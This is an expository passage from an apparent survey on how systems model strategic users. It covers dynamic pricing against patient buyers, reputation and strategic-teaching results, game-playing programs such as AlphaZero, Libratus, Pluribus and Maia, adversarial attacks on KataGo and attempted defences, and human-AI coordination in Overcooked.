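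*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) shows that the seller can remove the growth altogether by offering two options instead of one price. Suppose the seller has found that the buyer's value $v$ is between 0.5 and 1. It offers her the item for 0.625 or, for 0.25, a 50% chance of getting it. In practice, the second option might be a lower level of service. She gains $v - 0.625$ from the first and $0.5v - 0.25$ from the second, so she prefers the first if $v$ is above 0.75. The seller repeats each menu long enough that choosing the option she doesn't prefer, to mislead it, would cost the buyer more than she could gain afterwards.

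The designers of these algorithms worked out in advance how buyers would reason and built the result into the pace of the price cuts or the length of the tests, so the algorithms don't work out what the buyer is thinking. A very crude implicit model of a strategic user can therefore be enough, if someone has analysed the game correctly. Training might find similar schedules by trial and error, but only if the reward covers the whole series of sales and the buyers in training also adapt to the program. If the simulated buyers instead accepted every price below their value, the same training would favour a rapid search that real buyers could exploit.

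### When both sides are equally patient

Amin and colleagues also prove that every pricing algorithm has a regret of at least $H/12$ against some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, $H$ equals $T$, so the seller's regret averages at least $1/12$ per round, however long the game lasts. The seller can still quickly get a good estimate of her values if it sets prices at random and ignores her past choices, because she then gains nothing by lying. But once it uses that estimate to set prices, she has a reason to behave differently.

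Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss a related result, which they call the No Learning Theorem, in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* No policy that reacts to purchases earns more on average than the best fixed price if the seller knows how common each value is, the buyer's value never changes, and both sides are equally patient.

The souvenir shop shows why. Suppose its customers are now regulars, with the same limits as before: $12 for 70% of them and $8 for the rest. Let $x$ be the share of visits on which an $8 customer ends up buying, with later visits counting for less if both sides discount. She pays at most $8x$ per visit on average. A $12 customer could copy her behaviour and come out at least $4x$ ahead, so the shop must leave him that much and can collect at most $12 - 4x$. Its average revenue per visit is therefore at most

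$$0.3(8x) + 0.7(12 - 4x) = 8.4 - 0.4x.$$

This is largest when $x = 0$, which means charging $12 on every visit and never selling to the $8 customers. The best program needs data on the mix of customer types but not on any individual. It doesn't respond to what customers do, so they have no reason to mislead it.

This result depends on the buyer and seller being equally patient. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) shows that the seller can beat the fixed price if either side is more patient than the other. If the buyer is more patient, the seller should demand one large payment at the start for all future goods. If the seller is more patient, the best prices depend on the buyer's choices, and there is usually no simple formula.

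For instance, the souvenir shop's program could charge $11.50 and permanently cut the price to $8 after 20 refusals in a row. A $12 customer gains 50 cents per visit by buying. If he holds out, he gains $4 per visit, but only after 20 visits. If $\delta = 0.9$, that is worth about as much to him as 49 cents per visit starting now, so he buys. Over 1,000 visits per customer, the program averages about $10.40 per visit, compared with $8.40 from the fixed price. If customers don't discount future gains, they all hold out, and the average falls to $7.84. A program that reacts to purchases this way therefore depends on a good estimate of how patient its customers are.

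Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with a private type responds, as when an airport sets its security patrols and a smuggler chooses a target. When payoffs are random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows, even if the follower is as patient as the leader. This is probably because every customer in a pricing game wants to pass for someone who would pay less, while in most other games followers of different types want different things and gain little by posing as another type.

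Real conflicts between users and systems, however, are not random games, and many resemble pricing because users broadly want the same thing, such as a lower price or an approved loan. The result also requires the leader to keep to its announced policy. If the leader can't, followers may hide their types for fear of how it will use the information. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A typical example is a factory that produces less than it could to keep next year's target low.

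### Customers who change their data

A buyer can also mislead a program without refusing anything. In strategic classification, users alter the information about themselves that a system uses to judge them. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version, which goes back to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The system first chooses a rule, such as one for approving loans. Applicants then spend money or effort changing their applications to get a favourable decision.

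The same thing can happen with personalised prices. Suppose a shop charges 50 cents for each point on a score that it computes from a customer's browsing, and lowering the score by $m$ points takes her effort worth $m^2/40$ dollars. Her net gain, $0.5m - m^2/40$, is largest at $m = 10$, where she saves $5 for $2.50 worth of effort. If the shop treats the scores as accurate, it undercharges everyone by $5. More data won't reveal the mistake, because everyone's score is ten points too low. If the shop expects customers to lower their scores, it can add $5 to every price. Customers still lower their scores by ten points, because each point still saves them 50 cents, but the shop now charges the price it intended.

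*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a general version of this result. Under standard conditions, the regret of any policy that treats reported features as truthful grows in proportion to $T$, while a policy that anticipates manipulation can reduce this to $\sqrt{T}$. The better policy begins with prices that don't depend on the features, so buyers have no reason to misreport their features and the seller sees the true ones. If the seller doesn't know what manipulation costs, it can estimate this by comparing the same buyers' data from before and after the data start to affect prices.

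*SALE* (2026) tested a method of this kind in a simulation with about 200,000 rounds. With a target of 0.5% for return visits, the method's regret was 2.42 million monetary units, compared with 3.06 million for a method without personalised test prices and 5.17 million for RMLP-2, from a family of methods that take the data at face value. Buyers' beliefs about the seller's policy can matter too. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) proves that a seller bound by fairness rules can also have regret proportional to $T$ if it ignores how buyers learn whether its prices are fair.

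These models assume that the system leads and its users follow. Tijana Zrnic and colleagues showed in 2021 that which side leads depends on who adjusts faster. If a bank revises its rule once a year and applicants adapt within weeks, the bank leads, and it has to predict their reaction to choose a good rule. If the bank retrains its model every day and applicants adapt slowly, the applicants lead, because the model is always responding to what they currently do. The bank then needs only a model of their present behaviour. Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can be better off when the applicants lead.

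Cursor, which can retrain its suggestion model within hours, is probably closer to the second bank. Fast retraining reduces the need to predict how users will adapt, but it also lets a patient user influence the system more quickly.

Nair and colleagues reverse the roles in another way. The user commits to a way of choosing, and the system responds. Their example is a booking site that picks which photographs of a hotel to show. The site cannot show anything false, but it can show whichever true details will get the user to book. Users who take the selection at face value are easy to exploit, but learning even a little from past stays helps them considerably. In this model, the system can also gain by showing fewer details, because the user then has less to learn from. The system needs an accurate strategic model of the user because it chooses what to show by predicting whether the user will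 book.

It is harder to establish how many deployed systems anticipate strategic users. Researchers at Google, Yandex and Meta have written papers on strategic buyers, and Amin and colleagues cite evidence that strategic bidding by advertisers in search engine auctions reduced the seller's revenue. Some companies therefore have a reason to anticipate strategic users. But most of the research consists of proofs and simulations. It is hard to find public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a deployed pricing or screening system predicts how a particular person will react to its output, rather than what people with similar data tend to do.

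### Building a reputation with a program

Game theorists studied patient players who influence others' expectations long before pricing algorithms became a concern. Suppose a customer values a coffee at $5 and visits a café every day. The café's program charges her either $4 or $2, whichever has the higher expected revenue that day. She would certainly buy at $2, so the program charges $4 only if the probability that she will buy at $4 is at least one half. It assigns a 5% probability to her being stubborn, meaning she never pays more than $2. She isn't stubborn, but she can behave as if she were.

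The program charges $4 only when it assigns a probability of at most one half to a refusal. Since a stubborn customer would certainly refuse, Bayes' rule implies that each refusal at least doubles the probability that the customer is stubborn, from 5% to at least 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. After at most four refusals, the program charges $2 from then on. The customer has given up a gain of $1 on each of those days and receives $3 every day afterwards. Refusing is therefore worth at least $3\delta^4/(1-\delta)$, compared with $1/(1-\delta)$ from paying $4 every day, so she gains by refusing if $\delta$ is above 0.76. If the initial probability had been one in a thousand, she would have needed at most nine refusals.

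Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result. A player's commitment payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, is what the player earns by fixing an action in advance and letting the other respond to it. If a long-lived player's opponents assign any positive probability to the player being committed to that action, the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least an amount that approaches the commitment payoff as the player's discount factor $\delta$ approaches 1. The opponents must care only about the current round, because they are myopic or because each plays only once. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts this with the folk theorem, under which many outcomes are possible if everyone is certain of the patient player's type. A small doubt about that type rules out the outcomes that are bad for the player.

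The theorem needs modifying when players don't move at the same time, because some behaviour is then never observed. A borrower who wants a reputation for repaying can't build one with a bank that refuses to lend to her. The bank never sees whether she would have repaid, so it has no reason to change its forecast.

Noise is less of an obstacle to building a reputation. A café's program may be unable to distinguish a refusal of the price from a day when the customer just didn't feel like coffee. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to imperfectly observed actions. Each refusal is then weaker evidence, so a reputation takes longer to build, but the delay matters very little to a sufficiently patient player.

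A known end date doesn't necessarily remove the incentive either. Suppose the customer will move away after 30 visits, and the program assigns zero probability to her being stubborn. On the last day she would buy at $4, so the program charges $4. Her behaviour on the previous day can't change that, so she buys at $4 then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. She gains $30 in total. If the program instead assigns a 5% probability to her being stubborn, she can refuse until the price falls, after at most four refusals, and gain at least $3 on each of the other 26 days, for a total of at least $78. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed similarly that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small doubt about a player's type can sustain cooperation until near the end of a long game with a known last round.

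In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when a player's actions are observed with noise, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew the player's type. For example, a host on a holiday rental site might earn a high rank by cleaning thoroughly before every stay. A single bad review could be bad luck, so the host can then skip some of the work at little risk. But a ranking program that keeps learning will eventually predict the host's real habits, and the reputation will disappear. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because a patient host can collect most of the benefit before that happens.

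A system that optimizes for future payoffs as well as immediate ones is harder to influence. The café's program could accept some lost sales to find out whether the customer would give in. It would then need to predict how long she would hold out, as well as what she would do that day. The reputation bound doesn't automatically apply to such opponents, who can sometimes limit what a patient player gains.

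### Teaching a learner

Reputation theorems assume opponents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows that many other kinds of learners are vulnerable too. Strategic teaching means acting against one's immediate interest so that a learning opponent comes to behave in a way that is more profitable for the teacher. In the paper's example, Rowena and Colin each choose one of two actions, which can represent how much two competing firms produce. Each pair of payoffs lists Rowena's profit first.

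| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Whatever Colin does, Rowena earns the most in any single round by producing a medium amount. Colin's best response is to produce a medium amount too, so both earn 13. But if Colin's learning rule uses only his own profits and what he sees Rowena do, she can earn more by always producing a lot. He then learns to produce little, because that earns him 7 instead of 6, and Rowena earns 15. Because the rule doesn't use Rowena's profits, Colin can't use it to distinguish this strategy from a real preference for producing a lot.

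Schipper proves that teaching works against any learning rule that ignores the other player's payoffs but reliably reaches a single-round equilibrium in games that have one without randomisation. Averaged over all such games, the teacher can earn at least the commitment payoff, which is strictly more than it would earn by using the learning rule itself.

He finds two narrow classes of games in which such a learner is safe. In the first, each player can find a best action by discarding those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The single-day game between the petrol stations is an example, because nothing the other owner does could teach a learner to prefer the high price. In the second, both players like the same outcome best, so neither gains by leading the other away from it. In either case, teaching usually becomes profitable again if the learner must use one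 rule for a broader range of games, where it can no longer infer enough about the other player's payoffs from its own.

People sometimes teach this way. Schipper describes an experiment in which participants chose production levels against a computer that always gave the best response to their previous choice. At equilibrium each side would have earned 1,296 per round, but a participant who committed to the best fixed level would have earned 1,458 once the computer had adjusted. One participant found a repeating cycle of four production levels that earned even more and was very close to the best possible strategy against this computer.

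A system can resist teaching without a user model. A rule that copies whichever player did best in the last round is surprisingly hard to manipulate, although it doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. A user model also isn't always enough to prevent teaching. Schipper points out that teaching can work against the Bayesian players of Kalai and Lehrer.

### Users who mislead their own agents

Users may even have a reason to mislead a system that works for them. Advertisers often tell a software agent how much a customer is worth to them, and the agent then bids for them in thousands of auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users should tell such agents the truth.

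In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs 0.5 to make. Each firm reports its cost to its own agent, and the agents learn through repeated play how much to produce. If both firms are honest, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm instead reports a cost of 0.375, its agent raises production to 1/4, the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the dishonest firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. If both firms report whatever is best for them given the other's report, each reports a cost of 0.4 and earns only 0.02.

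Both agents minimise regret, so each adapts well to what the other has done. But neither predicts how the other will react to it, and Kolumbus and Nisan say that such agents lack a theory of mind. The user makes that prediction instead and acts on it by giving their agent false information. An agent that could predict its rival's reaction might have raised production by itself, and the user could then have given it accurate information.

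In another example, misreporting leaves both users better off than if they had been honest. Learning agents also reverse the usual incentives in auctions. When people bid directly, bidding their true value is best in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. When learning agents bid for them, users have a reason to lie to their agents in the second-price auction but prefer to be honest in the first-price one.

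### A program that expects help

Users can also try to steer a system to help it. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a word game. A person picks a secret word, and a program tries to find it by asking whether other words are relevant to it. The person answers yes or no and tries to help the program find the word as fast as possible.

One version of the program had a passive user model, which treats each answer as a report on how relevant the word is. The other had an active user model, which assumes that the person predicts the program's next question and chooses answers to steer it. For example, if the secret word is "violin" and the program asks about "music", a player who expects "yes" to lead to many questions about singers might answer "no". The passive model would count this as evidence against every musical word, but the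 active model can allow for the player thinking about the next question because it contains a model of the player, which in turn contains a model of the program.

Ten people played with both versions for 20 different words. The program with the active model did noticeably better, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. This fits Schipper's exception for games in which both players like the same outcome best. The player has no reason to exploit the program, but the program can still misread the player's answers unless it predicts why she gives them. The study had few participants, all instructed to help, so it provides little evidence about how well such a model would cope with users who had other aims.

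## Chess, Go and poker programs

A chess program can beat the world champion without any information about him, because every two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. A program that guesses someone's secret word, by contrast, has to interpret that person's answers.

### The minimax guarantee

Suppose a program and a person each show one side of a coin. The program wins 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and it loses 2 if the sides differ. If it shows heads with probability $p$, it wins on average

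$$4p - 2(1-p) = 6p - 2$$

against someone who shows heads, and

$$-2p + (1-p) = 1 - 3p$$

against someone who shows tails. Raising $p$ helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The two are equal at $p = \tfrac13$, where both are zero. A program that shows heads a third of the time therefore breaks even on average against any mixture of heads and tails, even if the person has read its code, as long as she can't foresee its random choices. Showing heads half the time is less safe, because someone who always shows tails would then win 0.5 per round.

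The person can also hold the program to zero, by showing heads a third of the time herself, so zero is the value of this game. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$ in this sense:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v,$$

where $x$ is the program's strategy, $y$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the program's average payoff. The left side is the most that the program can guarantee itself, and the middle is the least to which the opponent can hold it. An equilibrium strategy secures $v$ against everyone because the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already the most damaging reply. Anything else she does costs her nothing at best, and whatever she loses, the program gains. With a partner, whose mistakes hurt both sides, the guarantee fails.

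Predicting the person can still raise the program's winnings. If she shows heads half the time, the program can earn 1 per round by always showing heads. But if she notices and switches to tails, it loses 2 per round until it changes strategy. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the amount beyond the game's value that the best possible opponent can win from it. Always showing heads has an exploitability of 2, showing heads half the time has 0.5, and showing heads a third of the time has none. To find that last strategy, the program needs the exact stakes but no information about the person.

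### Learning chess from self-play

Chess is far too large for anyone to calculate an equilibrium, so programs approximate one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play with only the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $p_a$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet examined much. This gives a second, better set of move probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends with result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

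$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the forecast of the result, and the second makes the network's move probabilities more like the search's. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's specialised chips. In a match of 100 games it won 28 and drew the rest. Critics later disputed the conditions of the match, but programs of this kind are far stronger than any person. AlphaZero also rediscovered the most popular human openings without having seen a human game, so a program's similarity to human players in some respects is poor evidence that it learned from them.

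AlphaZero chooses its moves by predicting how its opponent will reply, as a program with a strategic user model would. Its search uses the same network for both sides, though, so it predicts the replies it would make itself. A program that haggled this way could lose money, but in chess the assumption does little harm because it is close to assuming the best reply. A plan that wins against the best reply also wins against a weaker one, so the plan can still work when the prediction is wrong.

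AlphaZero's long horizon also does not lead it to model people, because no people take part in its training. Its reward arrives only at the end of the game, so training takes account of consequences dozens of moves later. In a recommender, training over such a long horizon would encourage the system to track its viewers.

The program gives up some chances to beat weaker opponents. If every move leads to a draw against perfect play, a perfect player has no reason to prefer the one that a beginner would probably get wrong.

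### Poker with two players

Poker players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to randomise. Someone who never bluffs gives away the strength of their hand with every bet. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, plays the two-player version of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, it first solves a simplified version of the game to produce a strategy they call its blueprint. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a later poker program, illustrates the simplification with the ace and king of hearts, which count as almost the same hand as the ace and king of spades before any shared cards appear.

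The blueprint comes from a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won by acting differently at each point. Suppose that at one point, calling would have earned 30 chips more in total than its actual play, raising 10 more, and folding less. The next time it reaches that point, it calls with 75% probability and otherwise raises. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

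Starting in the third round of betting, Libratus recalculates its strategy for the rest of the hand in finer detail, and it does so again after every later bet. Older programs rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest size in their simplified game, so opponents could choose sizes that the program would misjudge. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports experiments in which recalculating made strategies much less exploitable.

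Libratus also used its human opponents' play to find weaknesses in its own strategy, rather than in theirs. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes a component that looked for holes the opponents had found in the program's strategy and repaired them to bring its play closer to equilibrium.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did against it. The Gradient's *Libratus* gives its winning margin as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. That is a huge margin at this level, but it doesn't show how much Libratus would have lost to the best possible opponent. Nobody can calculate that loss for the full game. The guarantee comes closest to being true in a smaller version of poker with fixed bet sizes, where, according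 to *SpinGPT*, the 2015 program Cepheus reached a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover six players

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, which they developed with Facebook, plays six-player poker. The game is still zero-sum, since one player's winnings come from the others' losses, but the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

In a game with three players, one can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose on average. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin. If one shows a different side from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, because neither side is then better than the other. But if one player chooses at random while the other two always show heads, the random player is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The other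 two need not have conspired, because everyone showing heads is also an equilibrium and they may have settled on that one.

Facebook AI illustrates the same difficulty with a game in which each player wants to be as far as possible from the others on a ring. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but players can be equally spaced in infinitely many ways, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not choose the same one. This isn't a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. With more players, avoiding a loss can depend on predicting what the others will do.

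The poker program Pluribus learned its basic strategy, called the blueprint, through self-play, and it didn't adapt to its opponents' habits. When it looked ahead, it allowed for each player following the blueprint or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. This made its plans less dependent on a single assumption about how the others would play, but all four possibilities came from Pluribus's own strategy.

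The evidence for Pluribus's approach therefore comes from its results. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the program beat groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands, drawn from 13 players who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In separate trials, individual professionals played 5,000 hands each against five copies of the program, and according to *SpinGPT*, one top professional finished roughly even. Poker may be unusually easy for this approach, because its rules forbid players to cooperate and many hands soon come down to two people. Pluribus's success is therefore weak evidence about games where players can help each other.

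### Strong play and predicting people

If self-play taught a program about human players as a side effect, a strong program should be good at predicting their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this on 10,000 games from each of nine rating levels on the website Lichess. It excluded opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made in a hurry. Versions of Stockfish that looked between 1 and 15 steps ahead chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched the human move at most 46% of the time.

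Maia is a set of neural networks of the same type as Leela's, trained on human games instead of self-play, with 12 million games for each skill level. The networks matched up to 52.9% of human players' moves, and each was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on. One strong version of Leela matched about 40% of moves, whether the players were weak, average or good.

Leela's score of 46%, compared with Maia's 53%, probably overstates what it has learned about people. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, and anyone who knows chess can predict it. Maia was also better at predicting blunders, which a program can't foresee just by finding good moves. Looking ahead makes a program stronger, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a little search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

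Greater playing strength doesn't seem to make a chess engine better at predicting human moves. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Leela on another set of games, and the strongest predicted 44.0% of moves, slightly fewer than the weakest. The paper's own network, also called Maia-2, predicted 53.25%. It takes both players' ratings as inputs because people may play differently against stronger opponents.

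*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison, using one network design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, the design became Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. Trained on Leela's self-play games, it made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The training games therefore largely determine whether the network learns to predict people or to beat them.

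Predicting a person's move also requires different information from finding the best move. In chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, so Tang and colleagues expected earlier moves to matter little and left them out. But Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven previous positions improved predictions substantially, perhaps because people follow plans. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that predicted 47.6% of human moves from the position alone, and 55.2% with the history of the game and the players' clocks. Records of a particular player also help. *Matilda* (2026) notes that early personal versions of Maia needed at least 5,000 games by one player, while a newer method needs about 20.

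Maia is a user model, but it isn't strategic when it just copies the move a person would make. A program that chose its own moves by searching through Maia's predicted replies would have a strategic user model. It could set a trap that would catch a beginner but not a master, which equilibrium play doesn't require.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned mainly from self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs solely to beat KataGo, by having them play repeatedly against a fixed version of it. When an adversary looked ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it a strategic model of its particular opponent, which KataGo lacked. The adversary could query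 KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until it was safe to do so, and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

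The ring attack took 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. With 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily. Wang and colleagues also show that predicting the opponent accurately can matter a great deal. When KataGo used a small amount of search, the passing adversary won 88% of games if it simulated that search in full, but only 15% if it assumed that KataGo wasn't searching.

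People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is a strong amateur player who learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a professional would almost never lose against anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

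### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, even when KataGo used little search. But after the adversary was trained further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search, with a slightly different ring.

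*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type of network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

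None of the three defenses stopped newly trained ring attacks, which won 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively against defended programs searching 65,536 steps per move. The nine rounds of training still gave some protection. An adversary that had not taken part in them, and that used less than 5% as much computation as was used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% at 4,096 steps. A different attack, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones at a bad moment, also worked best when KataGo searched little.

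Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that are equally strong and reason the same way, so its games may never expose a bad habit. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so training against a much wider variety of attacks might eventually work. However, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

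### Approximate play and the guarantee

The minimax guarantee covers only equilibrium strategies, and KataGo doesn't play one, so these defeats are consistent with the minimax argument. If two players alternate going first, an equilibrium player wins on average at least half of its games against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo is therefore evidence that KataGo's strategy is far from equilibrium, however well it does against people who try to play good Go.

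Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and training can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to find and remove the easy exploits, but it did so only for positions that copies of KataGo tended to reach. An opponent who plays badly in an unusual way can lead KataGo into other positions. A program's strength against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable it is. In the coin game, a program that shows heads half the time beats everyone who shows heads more than a third of the time, so it could look excellent until it meets someone who always shows tails.

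KataGo's weakness was a lack of information about Go. A model of its opponent might have helped it detect that something was wrong, but amateurs beat the adversary without one because they could see that the ring was in danger. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information with training methods that explore a wider range of strategies, including the kind of regret minimisation that Libratus used. They also suggest updating a program while its opponents are still learning to exploit it, as Libratus did when it repaired its strategy during the match. Anyone with a record of a winning game can beat an unchanged program the same way again.

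## Cooking games and Diplomacy

KataGo lost to opponents who were trying to beat it. A system that shares a task with a person can fail even when both want the same result, because each may wrongly predict what the other will do.

### Many equilibria

Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse meet in a narrow hospital corridor. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and get nothing. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good equilibria. If the robot trains with copies of itself, the copies will settle on one of the two and stop colliding, but nothing in the task determines which one. If the nurses have the other habit, the robot will collide with every one of them.

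The robot can guarantee itself an average of 0.5, whatever the nurse does, by choosing a side at random. A minimax guarantee like this is worth having in chess, where a perfect opponent would allow nothing better, but in the corridor it is only half of what the pair could get.

Real tasks contain many such choices. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 equally good combinations, so a robot that settled on one at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching a particular nurse on all ten.

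Information about people solves the problem, and some of it can be very coarse. If the robot knows that 70% of nurses keep right, it can always keep right and average 0.7 points per meeting. If it also recognises a nurse who never changes sides, it can copy what she did last time and average 9.7 points over ten meetings with her, instead of 7. Training that rewards each meeting separately would be enough to favour this, because the robot sees her choice without giving up any reward. However, the robot needs a memory that lasts from one meeting to the next. Its user model isn't strategic, because she picks her side regardless of what the robot does. It would become strategic if the robot moved early because it predicted that she would then make room.

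### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that self-play had done well in Go and similar games because those games are competitive. In their competitive example, a program picks the option that guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, a program picks the option that would earn 8 if both partners played perfectly, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

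They tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. They used five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily got in each other's way and one where neither cook could make soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing in pairs, about 16 games per kitchen, and split the recordings in two. They trained a network on each half to imitate people. One imitator became a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained in a group with other agents did no better. The agent trained with the first imitator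 did much better than all of these.

The same pattern appeared less strongly with 60 real people. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about level with the best of them in two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapted. For example, the self-play agents kept trying to leave the pot by one particular route even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. Such adaptation partly makes up for a system's failure to predict the person.

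An agent trained with copies of itself behaves as if everyone shared its habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for the human to take the soup, while the human was filling the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues also checked how well each network predicted the people in the study. The networks trained to imitate people did reasonably well, and the self-play agents did badly.

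The agent trained with an imitator has an implicit user model, learned from what worked with that partner. Training also gave it an incentive to anticipate reactions, because the imitator responded to where the agent went and what it put down. But the imitator did not learn during the agent's training, so the agent had no chance to discover or exploit the way people gradually adjust to a partner.

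An explicit strategic model can be fragile. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that chose its actions by computing what its partner would do next. It did well when it was given the exact network that controlled the simulated human, but it got stuck in loops when it was given a second network trained to imitate similar people in the same kitchen.

Varied training, rather than anything specific to people, could explain these results. The imitators act more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes an agent to more kinds of situation. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a group should have had the same benefit and didn't. They allowed, however, that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

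### Varied partners instead of human data

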